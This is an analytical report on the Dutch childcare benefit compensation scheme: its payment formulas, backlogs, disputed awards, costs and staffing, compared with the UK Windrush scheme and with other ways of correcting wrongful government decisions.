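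In the full assessment, UHT worked out what it owed each victim. Parents received the benefit they had lost, plus 25% of that amount for financial damage and €500 for each half-year the problem had lasted. The minimum total was €30,000. If a parent had lost €8,000 and the problem had lasted ten years, the calculation would give €20,000 before interest (€8,000 + €2,000 + €10,000), so she would receive the minimum. About 60% of victims received €30,000, and the average was about €40,400.

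A parent who disagreed could object. UHT settled many objections by agreement, without a formal decision. It fully or partly upheld 37% of those it formally decided, most often because it had to correct a calculation or look at another year. Only 92 parents gained recognition as victims at this stage. In late 2025, the independent committee that advises on objections took an average of 21 weeks to give its advice after receiving a complete file. The law normally allows 12 weeks for the whole decision, or 18 with an extension.

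Parents who were still waiting after the legal deadline could go to court. If the judge agreed that UHT was late, the court set a new deadline and a penalty for missing it. UHT usually met these court deadlines for full assessments but not for objections or claims for further damage, and it missed 79% of them overall. By the end of 2025, it had paid over €59 million in penalties for late decisions. On 3 June 2026, the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer gave UHT an effective incentive to decide on time. Penalties could lead UHT to handle some cases before others, but it needed experienced lawyers to shorten the queue.

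### The queue for further damage

Some parents lost more than the formula covers. By June 2026 over 20,000 had claimed for further damage, and the government expected about 26,000 claims in total. Originally, a committee examined each claimant's actual losses. On 12 February 2026 the government told parliament that about 9,000 parents were waiting for this committee, which could handle about 900 a year (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). It later estimated that the committee would need at least another ten to twenty years.

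Two faster routes now use fixed amounts for each type of loss. One is a foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), which interviews parents about what happened to them. The other is MijnHerstel, an online service that the government opened in December 2025. MijnHerstel is quicker, but about 80% of parents chose the foundation, according to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*. Parents whom the government wronged through forms and letters may well prefer to talk to someone outside it.

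The foundation handles about 300 claims a month but would need to handle at least 675 for the government to meet its deadline of the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At the September pace, it would finish about 4,500 claims between October 2026 and the end of 2027, rather than the required 10,100 or so. The government has set up a task force to speed up the work. MijnHerstel had dealt with just over 500 parents by early July, and about 75 had signed a settlement. By October the government expected to miss the deadline, and the state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, told MPs that another year would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026).

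### What €30,000 bought

In December 2020 the government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, so that they would not have to wait for an exact calculation. Parents did not have to prove how much they had lost before being paid, but one who had lost €1,500 could receive the same amount as one who had lost €15,000.

The government sped up the process less than it could have, because it also kept the full assessment. Only 3,337 parents, under 8% of recognised victims, took the €30,000 and declined the assessment. Most had good reason to continue, since the assessment could increase their payment and they could not claim for further damage without it. UHT therefore still had to carry out the slow, full assessment for almost everyone.

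A large flat payment can also attract people with weak claims. Applications more than doubled between April 2021 and the end of 2025, from 31,325 to 69,577. It is unclear from these figures how much the €30,000 contributed to the increase, because many genuine victims also needed time to hear about the scheme or to trust it.

The scheme's accuracy came into public dispute in June 2026, when the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. If the report is correct, nearly half of the recognised victims did not qualify, and together they received at least €600 million.

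The dispute is mainly about old letters. The tax authority had stopped many parents' benefits because they had supposedly not replied to a request for documents. UHT could find copies only of letters sent from 2017 onwards, so for earlier years it often could not prove that the tax authority had asked. When it could not find a copy, its policy was to believe a parent who said that no letter had arrived. Palmen acknowledges in a letter of 17 March (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026) that staff had warned that so many letters were unlikely to have gone missing. In the summer of 2024, officials learned of a log of the letters the tax authority had sent and the replies it had received. Government auditors then examined the log, and the ministry now treats it as reliable.

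Palmen rejects NRC's claim as incorrect and incomplete in a letter of 3 July, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argues that the log can show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent responded. Some parents handed in documents at an office, where staff did not always process them correctly. UHT also did not look for further signs of bias once it had found that the tax authority had wrongly stopped a benefit for lack of a reply. A parent whose letter appears in the log could therefore still be a victim for another reason.

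These are good reasons to doubt the figure of 20,000, but they do not show that the true number is small. Palmen says only fully reassessing every parent could settle the matter. She refuses to do this because it would distress parents and delay the remaining work. The government has also promised that parents can keep the money unless they knowingly gave false information or knew they did not qualify.

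An independent team could estimate the share of mistaken awards without reopening every case. It could reassess 400 randomly chosen parents, with a guarantee that the result would not affect their compensation. If most of them agreed to take part, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. It would come too late to change past payments, but it would help other governments decide how much evidence to require.

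UHT does use the log for objections and appeals. Two parents with the same history could therefore get different outcomes if one received a decision before the log became known and the other is still contesting hers.

### Where the €6.9 billion went

UHT's main compensation to parents accounts for only about €1.7 billion of the €6.9 billion, but much of the rest also went to families or their creditors.

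| Payment or debt relief by the end of 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Main compensation to parents | About €1.7 billion |
| Debts to public bodies written off | About €1.06 billion |
| Payments to 115,368 children, at about €7,000 each | About €0.8 billion |
| Private debts paid off for parents | About €0.2 billion |
| Penalties to parents for late decisions | About €0.06 billion |
| Payments to 5,261 former partners, at €10,000 each | About €0.05 billion |

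These items come to about €3.9 billion, with the amounts for children and former partners calculated from the number of payments. The rest of the €6.9 billion includes compensation for further damage and help from local councils, as well as UHT's staff and offices, so it is not the cost of administration alone. Councils' support cost €300 million in 2025, according to IamExpat. Written-off debts may also count differently in the total from cash payments, which would make the remainder inexact.

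The government has set aside about €4.3 billion for 2026 onwards. It expects to spend around 25% of this on running the schemes, 55% on compensation for further damage, and 20% on other payments and support.

### Finding the people and rebuilding the files

UHT relied on parents to come forward, partly because the tax authority's records did not reliably show who had suffered an injustice. A list of everyone who had repaid childcare benefit would have included people who did owe the money. Some victims had moved abroad or no longer opened government letters. Even among those who had applied, UHT could not reach 33 parents to finish their assessment, despite repeated calls and letters.

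UHT's staff then had to reconstruct what had happened up to two decades earlier. The tax authority had not kept complete decision records, so they assembled each file from several computer systems. A file could run from a few dozen pages to more than a thousand, and staff had to black out other people's personal data before sharing the file. In 2025 UHT took an average of 91 days to supply a file, mainly because of a backlog. The average fell to 45 days in 2026 after UHT added staff, reduced the number of checks, blacked out less and bought new software.

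UHT also saved time by asking parents what they needed. It had first offered a "personal file" with nearly every document about all of a parent's benefits, but these files took so long to compile that most requests were left in a queue. From the summer of 2025, staff called the parents in this queue and offered a smaller file about the childcare benefit. Of 2,376 parents they reached, 1,207 no longer wanted more information. Some may have lost interest only because they had waited so long.

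UHT also tried to save time by testing a system in which lawyers received files with less or nothing blacked out if they agreed to keep them confidential. It dropped the idea because staff still had to weigh up the interests of other people in each file, which meant they saved little time, and because lawyers could not always share the file with their own clients.

### New staff and changing rules

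UHT grew from the equivalent of 420 full-time staff in January 2021 to 2,320 four years later. New caseworkers had to learn the benefit rules of many different years and talk to parents who had reason to distrust them. The agency finished 5,333 full assessments by December 2021, and more than 22,000 in 2024 alone. But it could not recruit enough senior lawyers for the objections, and in 2025 an average of 3.8% of its staff left each month, partly because the agency had begun to shrink. It hired an outside team to handle objections, but problems with IT and with handing over cases cancelled out the expected gain.

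Changes to the scheme caused more delay. To help parents, the government repeatedly added or revised routes to compensation for further damage, and some parents put off their claims because they thought a better route might follow. Palmen has promised that the routes will not change again. Parents would have had less reason to wait if the government had guaranteed from the start that anyone who settled early would benefit from later improvements.

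### Pricing the harm that followed

A wrong demand for €10,000 can lead to unpaid rent, an eviction, a lost job and a divorce. The longer the organisation takes to correct the decision, the more of these losses it has to assess, and the harder it becomes to tell which of them the decision caused. A parent may have lost her job in 2014 because of stress over the debt, because her employer was closing, or for both reasons.

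The additional harm can be larger than the original debt. Parents who settled with the SGH foundation received over €76,000 on average for further damage, nearly twice the average main compensation. These parents are not typical of all victims, because people with large losses have more reason to claim.

Under the flat-rate routes, a parent generally has to show that a loss plausibly occurred, and the government assumes that the benefit problem caused it. The government sets stricter conditions for people who had to repay relatively little. A parent who considers the offer too low can ask for an individual calculation, but then has to show the cause and amount of the loss. The government expects many parents to receive less this way, and those who choose it cannot return to the flat offer. This discourages weak challenges, but it may also discourage a parent who has a strong case but cannot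 risk receiving less.

Money cannot adequately compensate for some losses. Recent estimates suggest that child protection services removed nearly 5,000 children of affected parents from their homes, and only 5% have returned, according to EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing*. A government-appointed committee concluded in 2025 that the scandal had played a large role in many of these removals. Paying the parents does not establish whether a child's removal was justified. About 300 of the children have asked parliament for a review of their cases. Researchers at the University of Groningen have offered since 2022 to carry one out, but the government has not agreed.

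### Is this a Dutch problem?

The UK's National Audit Office found in *Lessons learned: Government compensation schemes* (2024) that the British government had no central, coordinated approach to setting up compensation schemes, so departments started slowly and improvised. The Windrush scheme is one example. It compensates people, many from the Caribbean, whom the Home Office had treated as illegal immigrants although they had a right to live in the UK. The Home Office opened the scheme in 2019 with six caseworkers, despite estimating that it would need 125.

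The Windrush errors did not come from a risk model, which suggests that much of the Dutch delay would have occurred without one. Both governments announced compensation before they had the staff to assess claims. The British review supports the need for new staff and procedures as a cause of delay more directly than it supports lost files. How far lost files explain a delay depends on the records each organisation kept.

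Better coordination would not solve everything. The Netherlands had a dedicated agency, a special law and billions of euros, but still had to examine the lives of tens of thousands of people one at a time. But a permanent team could have supplied tested procedures and experienced managers in the first year. The Dutch government is now working on such a team to advise on future schemes, and in October 2025 Palmen visited the UK to learn from Windrush and two other British compensation cases.

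### Three ways to put decisions right

An organisation can reassess each case individually, pay everyone in a group the same amount, or reverse all decisions that share a known fault without waiting for people to apply.

| Method | Speed | Accuracy | Cost | Burden on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reassessment | Slow, because it needs skilled staff for every case | Highest, if the evidence still exists | High administrative cost | Heavy: an application, evidence and often a painful interview |
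| Flat payment | Faster, if staff need only check eligibility | Low: some receive too much and others too little | Low administrative cost, but more overpayment | Light, unless eligibility is hard to prove |
| Automatic reversal | Fastest, if the records identify the fault | High for the original decision, but leaves out later losses | Low for each case | Very light |

Whether flat payments are cheaper than individual reassessment depends on how many people without a valid claim apply. Suppose 10,000 victims have lost an average of €4,000 each, and assessing one claim costs €3,000 (invented figures). Reassessing every victim's claim and repaying the losses would cost €70 million, while paying each victim a flat €5,000 would cost €50 million. Each applicant who was not a victim would add €3,000 to the cost of reassessment or €5,000 to the cost of flat payments. Flat payments would therefore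 remain cheaper until there were 10,000 such applicants. But a victim who had lost €20,000 would receive only a quarter of what she was owed.

The Dutch government used something close to automatic reversal for a different group. These people had received housing, health or child benefits, and the tax authority had refused them a payment plan by wrongly alleging intent or gross negligence. UHT could identify them from its records, so they did not have to apply. It began this work in early 2025 and had paid about 4,800 of them by the end of the year. The same scheme covers people whom fraud investigators had treated with bias as a group, but UHT has to judge each of those investigations first, and it sent its first decision only in November 2025. HMRC had a similar advantage when it restored Child Benefit payments, because it could use tax records to see who still had a job in the UK.

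Automatic reversal can also benefit people who did owe money. If in 2020 the Dutch government had cancelled every demand to repay a full year's childcare benefit, it would have refunded some parents who had never used childcare. It could have limited this by first refunding only parents whose records showed they had paid most of their share, and assigning caseworkers to the rest. Parents with larger losses would still have needed an individual assessment, but the queue would have been shorter.
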